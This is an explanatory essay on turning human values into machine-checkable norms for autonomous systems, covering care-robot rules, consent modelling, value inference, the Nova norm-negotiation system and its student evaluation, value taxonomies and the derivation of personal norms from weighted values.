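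Writing rules is also harder than their simple form suggests. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight people wrote rules for a system based on a description of its capabilities. Two were engineers, and the others were specialists in fields such as law, medicine and ethics. They found the task challenging and time-consuming. The software did not warn them when they had forgotten to define an event or used the wrong type of data, so they often had to guess what had gone wrong. Better software can fix that problem, but it can't help a lawyer decide which exceptions a rule needs.

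### What a proxy loses

R3 contains a dangerous mistake. Someone who is unconscious cannot assent, so the robot would treat a person who has fallen and passed out like one who has refused help, and would not call for help. An automated check of the rules against the system's purpose revealed the problem. Calinescu and colleagues changed the exception to apply only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

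The mistake arose because the stakeholders wrote the rule for the usual case, in which assent and autonomy go together. But R3 covers only emergencies, when a person can have one without the other. The repaired rule still has a gap, because voice recognition can detect an answer but not autonomy, which Townsend and colleagues describe as the effective capacity to make decisions of one's own that matter in one's life. A person who is confused after hitting their head may well say no, and the repaired R3 would count that as a refusal.

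Townsend and colleagues accept that a set of privacy rules need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and claim only that rules can put certain key features of a principle into practice. This is a fair defence, since a robot that protects part of someone's privacy is better than one that ignores it. But it makes Van de Poel's requirement that the norms together be a sufficient response to the value very hard to meet. As with the number for cage space, inspectors may also check the proxy and forget what it stood for.

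Proxies may also be biased towards what the robot can already detect, because each must map to a capability. Calinescu and colleagues allow for this by letting stakeholders go back and add a capability, as they did with responsiveness, or remove one that causes trouble. They also think developers should abandon the project if no combination of capabilities and rules is acceptable. A developer who has already paid for the robot will be tempted to look for an easier proxy first.

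### Recording the value behind each rule

R3 does not mention autonomy. An engineer who found the rule a few years later would have to guess why it bans a call for help, and might delete the exception as a mistake. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, published in February 2026, tries to prevent this by recording each value as a goal and deriving the rules from the goals. The paper describes a network of body-worn medical sensors that monitors for emergencies and adapts when the patient changes their consent.

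The method consists of elicitation, modelling, analysis and negotiation. In elicitation, stakeholders describe what the system should do, which principles matter and how it should adapt. The method uses the approach of Townsend and colleagues to elicit the principles. In modelling, the team fills in a form for each normative goal. For example, the goal Vital Signs Consent is to monitor only the vital signs that the patient has authorised. Its form lists medical ethics and the regulations on healthcare and data protection as sources, autonomy as the principle, and assent or consent as the proxy.

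The form also contains a formal version:

∀s ∈ Sensors: (ConsentStatus = Full ∧ s ∉ AuthorizedSensors) ⇒ ¬Monitor(s)

This means that if the patient has given full consent, the system must not monitor any sensor the patient has not authorised. Read literally, the formula places no limit on monitoring when consent is only partial, which is when a limit matters most. The model has a separate task for partial consent, so the system may still behave properly, but the formula and the sentence beside it do not express the same norm. The difference is at least easy to spot because the two appear together.

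The team then breaks the goals down into tasks, and software translates both into SLEEC rules using fixed templates. If a goal is to achieve something, for example, the software writes a rule of the form "when this happens and this condition holds, then do that". If an event should stop a task, the software writes a rule against continuing the task after that event. Engineers can trace each rule back to a task, a goal and a principle.

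The researchers ran a checker on the rules and found a conflict. If a patient switches to partial consent while the system is monitoring them outdoors, one rule requires the monitoring to continue and another forbids it. The researchers brought together two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer responsible for the sensor network to negotiate a solution. The engineer explained that nobody could switch off the sensors without compromising the system. The three agreed that the system should anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the requirement restricting outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

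The preliminary evaluation consisted of this one session. It shows that the method can bring a conflict to people's attention and give them something concrete to discuss. The solution is troubling, though, because the goal was about autonomy. Anonymous data may protect the patient's privacy, but under the new rules the patient's decision no longer stops the outdoor tracking. The researchers distinguish non-negotiable hard constraints, such as safety and certification, from values such as autonomy and privacy, which allow trade-offs. Yet they list data-protection regulations among the sources of the consent goal, which suggests that at least part of that goal is a hard constraint. No patient took part in the session, and a patient might have asked for sensors that they could take off.

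### Who decides which values count

Townsend and colleagues want a wide range of people involved, including users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public as well as lawyers and engineers. In practice the groups have often been narrower. The eight people in the *LEGOS-SLEEC* experiment all took part as professionals. Kayal and colleagues did ask people who would live with the technology, but only twelve, all from one town.

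The choice of participants matters because discussion may not settle disagreements. Townsend and colleagues value consultation because it makes the resulting rules legitimate, but they warn that longer discussion can reveal deeper disagreement than people had supposed. They expect that we will have to live with some moral conflicts. If so, the rules will reflect a compromise among whoever took part, and their claim to legitimacy will be weak if the people most affected were not included.

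Calinescu and colleagues say that if stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements, even after revisiting earlier steps, the developers may have to cancel the project. They count this as a positive outcome because it keeps an agent that could violate norms out of use. That seems right for some agents. But if a person could live at home only with a robot's help, cancelling it also reduces their autonomy. Stopping when people disagree favours those who prefer the status quo.

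Some decisions are made before any discussion with the people affected. In Kayal's study, the researchers chose Rokeach's list. In the SLEEC process, much of the material comes from philosophers and international bodies, although stakeholders can add to it. Calinescu and colleagues point out that people without technical training tend to propose rules that no one can implement, while engineers miss a norm's subtleties. They recommend training both groups. Until they are trained, whoever runs the meeting has a lot of influence over which suggestions become rules.

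### Inferring values from behaviour and text

A meeting has room for perhaps a dozen people, but researchers on value inference want to estimate the values of thousands from what those people do and write. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (2023) divides the task into three steps: identifying which values are relevant in a context, estimating how each person ranks them, and combining the rankings into one for the group.

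Behaviour is worth studying because people's answers to questionnaires are often incomplete or hypothetical and may not match what they do. Lists of values such as Rokeach's are also too generic for many applications, and the same person may rank values differently in different contexts. For example, someone who usually puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

However, behaviour is hard to interpret. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain a person's choices, but critics object that it cannot estimate both what someone wants and how rationally they pursue it. If a mother tracks her son's phone all day, she may care a great deal about his safety, or she may have forgotten to turn tracking off. People's stated reasons can help distinguish such cases. In a survey about green energy, Siebert and colleagues estimated people's values from both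 their choices and their written reasons, and gave priority to the reasons.

Choosing how to combine the rankings is also a value judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three people rate the importance of privacy at 2, 2 and 9 out of 10. A utilitarian method picks the rating with the smallest total distance from everyone's, which is 2. An egalitarian method makes the largest distance as small as possible, which gives 5.5. The egalitarian method takes more account of the person who differs from the rest, but it is also easier to manipulate. If that person claims a 10, the egalitarian rating rises to 6, while the utilitarian one stays at 2. Where people fall into distinct groups, a single ranking may represent nobody, and it may be better to compute several.

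*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* proposes that software make a first estimate of people's values and then help them reflect on it. People are often unaware of their own values until they face a concrete choice, so some of what matters to them will not show up in the data. In an imagined public debate on Covid-19 rules, a program estimates that a participant called Amber ranks values very differently from the group. The program might have misread her behaviour, its list of values might lack one she cares about, or she might not accept its picture of the group. It asks her why she voted for a particular proposal, and she can discuss the estimates with others.

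Even an accurate ranking of values does not determine a norm. If a family puts independence above safety, somebody still has to find a proxy for those values and write a rule, with exceptions, for when an app should report a detour on the way home from school. Inference could help people decide which values to consider and help a small group see that its members are unusual, but it can't show that a common value is a good one.

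### Evidence for the procedures

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a November survey by Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), reviews 355 papers on building agents around large language models. Only 26 deal with requirements, compared with 215 on testing. The evidence for methods that obtain requirements from people comes mainly from prototype demonstrations and follow-up feedback, which can show that a procedure produces usable requirements but not whether it missed important ones. Ge and colleagues also found little systematic comparison between procedures.

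Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees about what would make them trust a chatbot for a company's human resources department, then refined the results in a two-day workshop with five AI experts. Employees worried about unreliable answers, so the researchers required the chatbot to cite sources that users could check and to decline to answer when it had no supporting information. They then tested a prototype on synthetic data and interviewed people again. Security concerns also became requirements, but the prototype left out the safeguards specific to the organisation, which shows that developers may elicit a norm without implementing it.

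Norms can also be derived from possible harms. Doshi and colleagues list the people an agent affects and what those people value, work out what losses they could suffer, and derive requirements that would prevent those losses. For an agent that manages a calendar, the values of privacy and timely communication led to norms that it must not reveal unrelated private information and must notify people when an event changes. The researchers turned these norms into limits on what the agent may put in an email and on the order of its actions. Using a formal model, they confirmed that the limits could rule out unsafe sequences of actions, but they have not yet studied developers using the method or tried it on real workflows.

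Ge and colleagues also describe a benchmark for form-filling assistants that uses people's judgements about what information is necessary and relevant. Its scoring rules allow identified norms to override those judgements, so an assistant can score well by acting against what people said.

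## Writing down which values a norm promotes or demotes

Engineers who maintain a care robot can trace its rule about emergency calls back to the value of autonomy if someone has recorded the link. A program that compares or negotiates rules also needs this link, in a form it can compute with. Some researchers put the value into the norm itself, as in "respect privacy". Others keep norms about ordinary actions and add separate statements about which values those actions promote (further) or demote (set back).

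Many formal languages for norms don't record which values a norm promotes or demotes. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) turns what people tell an agent into records with a context, a behaviour and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). If a user called Karli says "You may share my prescriptions with my husband", the agent can store the permission but not her reason for giving it, so it can't work out from the record whether she would mind her sister knowing.

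### Norms that name a value

*From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions* (Grossi and Dignum, 2005) starts from a ban on age discrimination. In deontic logic this becomes F(discriminate(x, y, age)), which forbids an action called "discriminate". The programs in an online auction have no such action, only ones such as rejecting a bid or asking for a date of birth, so a monitor that checked for "discriminate" would never report anything.

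Such a norm becomes testable through counts-as rules, like those that Dignum uses to link requirements to norms. Spanish regulations require a living organ donor to consent before a transplant. In that context, signing form 32 counts as consenting. In simplified notation:

`[hospital] sign_form_32 ⇒ [regulation] consent`

The brackets show the level at which a statement holds, and the arrow points from a more concrete level to a more abstract one. If signing the form is the only way to consent, the obligation to consent amounts to an obligation to sign.

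The arrow is weaker than ordinary implication. Grossi and Dignum allow exceptions, so signing the form can count as consent even though signing it under threat does not. With ordinary implication, both would count. The rules also vary between contexts. Under Dutch regulations, "personal data" in a register of severe crime includes financial data and data about nationality, but the term can cover different data in a provisional police register.

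Grossi and Dignum (2004), in *Abstract and Concrete Norms in Institutions*, give several reasons to keep the abstract norm as well as the rule about form 32. Laws use abstract terms, which last longer than any particular form, and two hospitals can obey the same national norm with different paperwork. Abstract norms are also shorter. For example, *Governing Governance* (2017) uses the norm "you should not disrespect someone's privacy". Storing metadata counts as storing personal data, and storing personal data without consent counts as disrespecting privacy, so this one norm replaces a long list of prohibitions. The method is still in use, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* includes such rules in a system for agents that learn by trial and error.

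These rules give a yes-or-no answer about one value. With them, a program can conclude that storing metadata without consent violates the privacy norm, but it cannot represent that written consent protects privacy better than spoken consent, or that the same metadata might help catch an attacker. A program that has to weigh privacy against another value needs information about how each action affects both.

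### Norms about ordinary actions

Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021) describe Nova (short for "norms and values"), a system that negotiates norms on behalf of people who rank values differently. Nova represents a norm as t(subject, object, antecedent, consequent), where the type t is a commitment (c), a prohibition (p) or an authorization (a). The subject is the party that the norm binds or authorizes, and the object is the other party. The antecedent is the condition that brings the norm into force, and the consequent is what the subject must, must not or may bring about. A commitment is an obligation owed to a particular party, much as in Kayal's work on families.

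In their example, three parties want to regulate a hospital.

| Party | Value it ranks first | What it wants | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital administration | patient safety | Physicians should treat patients | `c(physician, hospital_administration, true, treat)` |
| Legal department | privacy | Physicians should not disclose sensitive information without the patient's consent | `p(physician, hospital_administration, true, disclose_information)` |
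| Government agency | national security | Government officers may access patients' information | `a(government_officer, hospital_administration, case, access_patient_information)` |

The antecedent `true` means that a norm always applies. Two of the three formulas do not match the sentences beside them. The legal department's sentence allows disclosure with consent, but its formula forbids disclosure altogether. The government's sentence has no condition, but its formula requires the agency to present a case first. A negotiator using the formulas would therefore bargain over slightly different rules from the ones the parties asked for.

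The three parties' wishes conflict in some situations. In a medical emergency, the ban on sharing information can slow treatment. If a patient is involved in a national security case, physicians may need to disclose information the legal department wants them to keep private.

In the traditional scheme, a permission is only the absence of a contrary obligation, so nobody can violate it. In Nova, however, whoever grants an authorization has to support its use. If the agency presents its case and the officer still cannot see the records, the hospital has violated the norm and is accountable to the officer. Similarly, a parent who authorizes a child to switch off location sharing at Grandma's would be at fault if the switch didn't work, whereas nobody would be at fault under a bare permission.

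The formal version is cruder than this idea. It counts an authorization as violated whenever the condition is met but the consequent never happens. If an officer presented a case and then lost interest, the hospital would therefore be in violation, although it had done nothing wrong.

### The predicates

None of these norms mentions a value. The links are in an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the roles, conditions and values in one field, which contains three kinds of statement:

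- `pro(consent, privacy)`: obtaining consent promotes privacy;
- `dem(access_patient_information, privacy)`: accessing a patient's information demotes privacy;
- `pref(written_consent, verbal_consent, privacy)`: written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy.

The `pref` statement is reversed for patient safety, because verbal consent is easier to get in an emergency.

Nova derives a norm's effect on a value from these statements. A commitment or authorization promotes a value if its consequent promotes the value and is better for it than the antecedent. A prohibition promotes a value if its consequent demotes the value and is worse for it than the antecedent. For example, one commitment requires staff who use a shared computer to log out afterwards. Logging out promotes privacy and is better for privacy than using a shared computer, so the commitment promotes privacy. A prohibition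 on physicians looking up patients they aren't treating demotes patient safety, because looking up information promotes safety.

Norms that always apply have the antecedent `true`, and the definitions provide no way to compare an action with `true`. Aydoğan and colleagues treat a norm that lets everyone access patient information as bad for privacy, but the program can reach that conclusion only if someone adds a comparison to the ontology. The rules also don't determine whether a norm promotes or demotes a value when its consequent combines an action that promotes the value with one that demotes it.

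An agent could also use such predicates to notice that a norm it has to follow demotes a value it holds. But the predicates have no quantities, so `dem` can't show that copying the whole archive demotes privacy more than looking at one file. Other researchers attach numbers to the links between actions and values, or use functions that measure how far a whole set of norms promotes a value.

### One counter-offer

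A Nova agent answers an offer by revising the norms in it. It can change a norm's subject or object (an actor revision), its antecedent or consequent (a proposition revision), or its type, for instance from an authorization to a prohibition. The agent can narrow the role authorized by a norm that demotes privacy, or widen the role bound by a norm that promotes it.

Each agent gives its values weights that add up to 1. A revision's score is the total weight of the values for which the new offer is better, minus the total weight of those for which it is worse. The agent keeps only revisions with a positive score.

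Aydoğan and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation between the government agency and the hospital administration, which here puts patient privacy above national security. The agency first asks for access without conditions. The hospital replies with a ban. The agency then goes back to an authorization but accepts a condition, that there must be a national security case:

`a(government_agency, hospital_administration, case, access_patient_information)`

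The hospital's agent can now work out a counter-offer in these steps, with invented weights of 0.5 for patient safety, 0.3 for privacy and 0.2 for national security:

1. It finds in its ontology that access demotes privacy and promotes national security.
2. It finds that "government officer" is a narrower role than "government agency".
3. It considers authorizing only an officer, which is better for privacy (+0.3) and worse for national security (−0.2). Nothing changes for treatment, so patient safety contributes 0.
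4. The total is +0.1, so the revision is an improvement, and the agent can offer it:

`a(government_officer, hospital_administration, case, access_patient_information)`

If the agency's weights are 0.6 for security, 0.3 for privacy and 0.1 for safety, it loses 0.3 from the same change. It might still accept the offer to get an agreement in time.

Going back to a complete ban would also score +0.1 for the hospital, since a ban too is better for privacy and worse for security. The score can't show that the ban is a far bigger change.

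The zero for patient safety depends on how the ontology is written. In the rule about physicians who look up patients they aren't treating, access to information promotes patient safety, which makes sense for a physician. But a predicate doesn't specify who acts. If the hospital's ontology contained that link and, with respect to patient safety, also ranked access above the existence of a case, an officer reading the file would count as promoting patient safety. Narrowing access to one officer would then score 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the hospital's agent would reject it. Whoever writes the ontology can prevent this by writing separate conditions for a physician's access and an officer's, if they foresee the problem.

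To plan ahead, the agent builds a norm-value graph. Each node is a possible offer, and each arrow is a revision that improves the offer for this agent, labeled with the revision's score. An offer's score is the sum of the scores along its best path. Narrowing access from "everyone" to the agency and then to one officer counts as two improvements. Oddly, adding a department between the agency and the officer would raise the final offer's score without changing anyone's access.

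The agent starts with offers deep in the graph, many improvements away from the other side's first offer, and concedes as the deadline approaches. Its target depth is the maximum depth multiplied by the share of time left. With a maximum depth of 10 and two of five minutes left, it looks for offers at depth 4. (The published formula has the current time where the time left should be, which would make the agent start with its worst offers and demand more over time.) Among the offers at that depth, it picks the one with the highest score, and if several tie, the one most similar to the other side's last offer. It accepts the other side's offer if that scores at least as high as its own next offer.

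### Values that always conflict

Privacy and national security conflict over access to records, but another norm could promote both. The commitment to log out of shared computers promotes privacy and would plausibly also help keep an investigation secret.

Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, argue that some pairs of values conflict inherently. They give each value a level that actions raise or lower, depending on the situation. For someone who values both frugality and quality, buying a flimsy plastic table for $100 instead of a sturdy wooden one for $200 raises frugality and lowers quality. If the wooden table is half price, buying it raises both, so these values conflict only in some situations. Two values conflict inherently if every action in every situation either raises one and lowers the other or leaves both unchanged. Their examples are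 a free market and a regulated economy, and the pro-choice and pro-life positions on abortion.

A program can detect an ordinary conflict between two values only once it knows what someone is going to do, because the conflict depends on the action. It can check for inherent conflicts, within one person's values or between two people's, without listing any actions.

The definition is very demanding, because a single action that helps both values refutes the claim that they are opposed. A law that breaks up a monopoly regulates the economy, and many people would say that it also makes the market freer. Defining a free market as an unregulated one would remove this counterexample, but it would also make the two a single value that people can be for or against. In Nova, weights of 0.5 on one and 0.2 on the other would then have the same effect as a weight of 0.3 on the first alone, since every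 change that added 0.5 would also subtract 0.2.

Chhogyal and colleagues consider a related objection, that one could invent an opposite for any value, such as an unhealthy lifestyle for a healthy one. They answer that inherently conflicting pairs correspond to values that occur naturally in society, and that nobody would value an unhealthy lifestyle. This is reasonable, but it makes the list of pairs depend on which values people hold, and the formal definition does not include that condition.

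### Sixteen students against Nova

Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova with 16 computer science students, who negotiated for the government agency while it represented the hospital. The students had five minutes and built each offer from four drop-down menus. Seven were in a "challenging" setting, where they had to obtain unrestricted access for the agency or one officer. The other nine were in a "concession" setting, where access for one officer with a national security case was enough.

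Each student negotiated with both Nova and a baseline program without knowing which was which. The baseline also started from its best offer but conceded one step per round, regardless of how much time was left, and chose at random among offers at the same depth. The table gives the averages. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for small samples.

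| Measure | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | g | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare (0–1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 0.61 | 8.56 | 9.78 | 0.23 |
| Rating of the agreement (0–10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 0.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 | 1.09 |
| Collaboration (1–7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 0.83 | 4.78 | 3.33 | 0.82 |
| Transparency (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 0.07 | 4.78 | 4.00 | 0.48 |

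Social welfare is the average of the two sides' scores for the agreement. Nova's advantage on this measure was large but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08 and 0.09), and the differences in the number of rounds were not significant either. Students rated Nova significantly better on all three of their ratings in the concession setting, but on none in the challenging setting. In the challenging setting, one student gave Nova 1 out of 10 and the baseline 10, despite reaching similar agreements with both.

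Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that Nova reaches better agreements faster, but the welfare figures suggest that it was better at reaching an agreement and that the agreements themselves were no better. Three students in each setting failed to reach any agreement with the baseline. If those failures counted as zero, the baseline's actual agreements averaged about 0.49 and 0.50, the same as Nova's. Many negotiations with the baseline alternated between authorizations and prohibitions for 10 to 15 rounds, whereas most of those with Nova ended in an authorization.

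Everyone also faced Nova first, so practice, fatigue or comparison with the first opponent could have affected the results. Because the baseline chose its offers by depth too, the experiment compares two ways of conceding and does not test whether the value predicates help. Testing that would require an opponent that negotiated without them.

The experiment also provides no evidence about behaviour after an agreement, because the students stopped once they had a norm or ran out of time. It does not show how officers would request records under the norm, how hospitals would respond, or whether patients would gain or lose privacy. The students were playing roles, with preferences the researchers had given them, so their satisfaction does not show whether people would accept such a norm for their own records.

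### Values as trees of concepts

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe the value itself in detail instead. They represent a value as a taxonomy of concepts that become more specific from top to bottom and end in properties that a computer can check. The taxonomy is like a tree, except that a concept can have more than one parent. For example, equal treatment can come under both social justice and equality.

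Their main example is fairness in uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party:

- fairness
  - reciprocity
    - balanced give and take
      - p1: people ask for help in proportion to how often they offer it
      - p2: people ask for help in proportion to how often others choose them to help
  - fair treatment
    - balanced division of labour
      - p3: tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers
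    - fair reward (no property yet)

The taxonomy can grow as people use the app. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that uHelp starts with p2. Some members keep volunteering but nobody chooses them, and the app then stops them from asking for help. The community adds p1 so that offers to help count too.

Each concept and property also has a measure of importance, here from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important), and a parent's importance is an average of its children's. To judge how well a community serves fairness, a program multiplies each property's importance by how far the community satisfies it, adds the results and divides by the number of properties. For example, if p1 has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and p3 has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9, the score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. This score is hard to interpret by itself because the formula divides by the number of properties and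 not by their total importance, so even a community that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75.

The taxonomy contains no norms. In the example, the community has norms that spread tasks over the volunteers, and these count as promoting fairness because they lead to a high score on p3. In Nova, a norm promotes privacy because the ontology's entries imply that it does. Nova can therefore assess a norm before anybody follows it, but it cannot discover that the norm works badly. Osman and d'Inverno's method could reveal this, because it checks the properties after observing or modelling how people behave under the norm, though any model of their behaviour has to be right. Properties can also apply to actions themselves, such as a rule that lying is never acceptable, so a taxonomy need not judge everything by its results.

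### Context, and who supplies the links

Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, explain how the branches of the fairness taxonomy arose. An association of single parents in Barcelona wanted to stop members from always asking for help and never offering any, so it understood fairness as balanced give and take. That made no sense for a community supporting older people, who should be free to ask without volunteering, so this community understood fairness as sharing the work evenly among the volunteers. It set the importance of p1 and p2 to zero and that of p3 to 0.9. In the example, the single parents then like the new idea and also adopt p3, giving it an importance of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for p1.

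A context is a set of conditions and holds when all of them are met, so a program could in principle detect which taxonomy to use. Osman and d'Inverno leave for future work how the program should get the importance of each property in a new context.

Nova handles context less directly. A norm's antecedent can limit when the norm applies, but the statements about values hold throughout the ontology. Verbal consent is better than written consent for patient safety because it is quicker in an emergency, but the `pref` statement has no condition for emergencies, so it also covers a patient waiting for a routine check-up. Designers can write a new ontology for each system, which Aydoğan and colleagues see as an advantage because an agent can keep its user's values from one negotiation to the next and needs to learn only how the new conditions relate to them.

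In Nova, the negotiating agents share a public ontology of names, and each also has a private ontology with its own view of what promotes which values, so two parties can disagree about whether access harms privacy at all. Someone still has to write the entries. The experiment did not test whether a hospital could do this, because the students were given their preferences.

Osman and d'Inverno have the people affected discuss and agree on the concepts, while engineers define the properties. Sometimes an institution supplies the top-level values. Doctors at a Barcelona hospital started from four established principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), but cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life also came up in discussion.

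The hand-over of values from people to engineers is a weak point, as the definition of p1 shows. In words, p1 requires people not to ask for much more help than they offer, but in both of their papers Osman and d'Inverno define it as a ratio of requests to offers greater than 1, which is the reverse. Under their scoring formula, with a maximum ratio of 5, a member who asks for help three times as often as they offer it scores 0.5 out of 1 for balanced give and take. An app built on this formula would favour the people the single parents wanted to stop. The mistake is easy to correct, but parents who had agreed to "balanced give and take" would have no reason to look at the formula.

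*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) derives these links from people's comparisons. A value starts as a label, and its meaning in a particular field is an ordering of the options by how well they serve it. For example, people might rank ways of travelling by sustainability without defining the term. Each person has their own way of combining the orderings for separate values into an overall ranking. People can make these comparisons without knowing formal logic, and they can spot a reversed ranking more easily than a reversed ratio. But an ordering doesn't explain why one option is better, so it is less help to a designer writing a norm for an option that nobody has ranked.

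## Calculating one person's norms from actions, values and context

In the methods described so far, people write the first version of each norm, even if a program later checks or negotiates it. In *What should I do?*, Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2018) instead have a program calculate the norms from numbers that describe how actions affect a person's values.

The method is designed for behaviour support agents, programs that remind people of things or help them change their habits. For example, John has a bad back, and his agent encourages him not to carry unnecessary things such as an umbrella. One day he gets caught in the rain without one and catches a cold. A better agent would know that carrying an umbrella is usually bad for John's health but good for it in the rain.

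The norms apply to John, and the agent uses them to decide what to encourage. Nobody else can hold him to them, and Tielman and colleagues accept that the norms can be seen as personal preferences about one's own behaviour.

### Inputs and rules

The program starts from a small tree, with an action at the top and its parts below. For example, preparing to drive includes finding the car keys and taking sunglasses. Someone marks each part as necessary or not and gives it a number for each value it affects, positive if the part promotes the value and negative if it demotes it. A context factor ⟨s, a, v, w⟩ means that situation s changes the effect of action a on value v by weight w. For John, taking an umbrella scores −1 for health, and the factor ⟨rain, takingUmbrella, health, +3⟩ raises this to +2 when it rains.

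The output is a set of norms of the form ⟨kind, person, parent action, action, situations⟩. For example, ⟨obligation, John, goingOut, takingUmbrella, {rain}⟩ means that John must take an umbrella when he goes out in the rain. The program derives the norms in this order:

1. Every necessary part becomes an obligation in all situations, whatever its numbers.
2. For every other part, the program adds up the numbers without any context factors. A positive sum gives an obligation, zero gives a permission, and a negative sum gives a prohibition.
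3. It recalculates the sum for each situation on its own, and adds a norm only if the sign has changed.
4. It does the same for pairs of situations, then for three at a time and so on, comparing each sign with those of the norms it already has for fewer situations.

*Deriving norms from actions, values, and context* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2019) added trees whose branches are alternative ways of doing the action, such as two routes to the doctor. A person can take only one route, so the program makes the one with the highest sum obligatory and prohibits the others. If several tie, the person may take any of them.

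If two norms about the same action conflict, the agent follows the one for the more specific situation, a principle lawyers call lex specialis. The program can therefore leave out norms such as "do not take an umbrella when it is not raining", because a general prohibition with an exception for rain has the same effect.

### Sunglasses in bright sun and when late

The main example in the 2018 paper is whether to take sunglasses when preparing to drive. The values are safety and punctuality, and the situations are bright sun and running late. The numbers here are invented. Taking sunglasses has an effect of +1 on safety and −1 on punctuality. Bright sun adds 4 to the effect on safety, and running late subtracts 2 from the effect on punctuality.

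| Situation | Safety | Punctuality | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +1 | −1 | 0 | may take sunglasses |
| Bright sun | +5 | −1 | +4 | must take them |
| Running late | +1 | −3 | −2 | must not take them |
| Both | +5 | −3 | +2 | must take them |

These norms, together with the obligation to find the car keys, are the five that Tielman and colleagues derive. The last row repeats the norm for bright sun, but it is necessary. Without it, a driver who was late on a sunny day would have an obligation and a prohibition that were equally specific, and lex specialis couldn't resolve the conflict.

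Permissions matter more here than in the traditional scheme, because a permission can cancel a more general norm. If sunglasses were normally obligatory and some situation brought the sum down to zero, the program would need a permission that releases the driver from the obligation.

The general norm also applies when the agent doesn't know the situation. If John's agent has no weather data, it applies the general prohibition and tells him to leave his umbrella at home. This is the same kind of problem as the phone with the dead battery.

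The 2019 paper's example is a choice between two routes to the doctor. Route A has +2 for safety, but late at night a weight of −5 lowers this to −3. Suppose route B is quicker and has +1 for efficiency at all hours. By day A scores higher, 2 to 1, so the person must take A and must not take B. Late at night B scores higher, 1 to −3, so the person must take B and must not take A.

The reason for the −5 is odd, though. Route A is normally safer because it has less traffic, but at night B has little traffic too. The −5 therefore describes how A compares with B, not an increase in A's danger. This makes no difference with two routes, because only the gap between their scores matters, but with a third, lowering A's score instead of raising B's could make the program choose the wrong route.

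### An error in the printed formula

The 2018 paper ties each context weight to one value, as in the umbrella example. But its formula for the sum does not specify which value the weight belongs to, and adds the weight to the action's number for every value. If S is the sum without context, n is the weight for a situation, and k is the number of values for which the action has a number, the correct sum is S + n, but the printed formula gives S + kn. The 2019 paper describes the calculation in words and adds the weight once.

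The difference can reverse a norm. Tielman and colleagues point out that snow makes cycling less healthy but doesn't affect its sustainability. Suppose cycling is an optional part of someone's weekend and scores +2 for health and +1 for sustainability, and snow has a weight of −2 for health.

| Case | Health | Sustainability | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | +2 | +1 | +3 | must cycle |
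| Snow, weight added once | 0 | +1 | +1 | must cycle |
| Snow, printed formula | 0 | −1 | −1 | must not cycle |

The printed formula subtracts 2 from sustainability as well, so its result is a prohibition on cycling. In general, the two versions give opposite norms when S and n have opposite signs and |S| lies between |n| and k|n|. Here |S| is 3, which lies between 2 and 4.

Neither of the paper's worked examples reveals the mistake. The umbrella affects only one value, so k is 1. In the sunglasses example the sum starts at zero, so n and kn always give a result with the same sign. The formula is also wrong for an action that affects no value in ordinary circumstances, because k is then 0 and no situation can change the norm. Anyone who programs the method should use the 2019 version.

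### Putting all values on one scale

Adding the numbers assumes commensurability, meaning that effects on different values can be measured on one scale. In the first row of the sunglasses table, +1 for safety cancels −1 for punctuality. The 2019 paper also assumes ratio measurability, which means that +4 is twice as much as +2 and zero means no effect. Tielman and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is trivial.

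Numbers are useful, however, because scores on a common scale avoid a problem that arises when the agent knows only how the options rank on each value. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method can combine several rankings into one without violating at least one of a few conditions that seem reasonable.

The objection is that some values may have no common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Ruth Chang calls this the small improvement argument.

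Under this rule, a person may take any of the alternatives that tie for the highest sum. Suppose a blind traveller can take a safer route with a helper or a riskier one alone, and the agent calculates a sum of 3 for each. The traveller may take either. If the city then improves one crossing on the safer route and its sum rises to 3.1, that route becomes obligatory and the other forbidden. Such a small improvement hardly seems enough to settle how much the traveller's independence is worth.

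Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Others think "better" is vague, like "bald", and has borderline cases. Chang thinks the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. All three views seem to count against treating scores of 3.1 and 3 so differently. A simple remedy would be for the agent to permit every option whose score is within some margin of the best. The user would get less guidance, but the program would no longer present a guess as an obligation.

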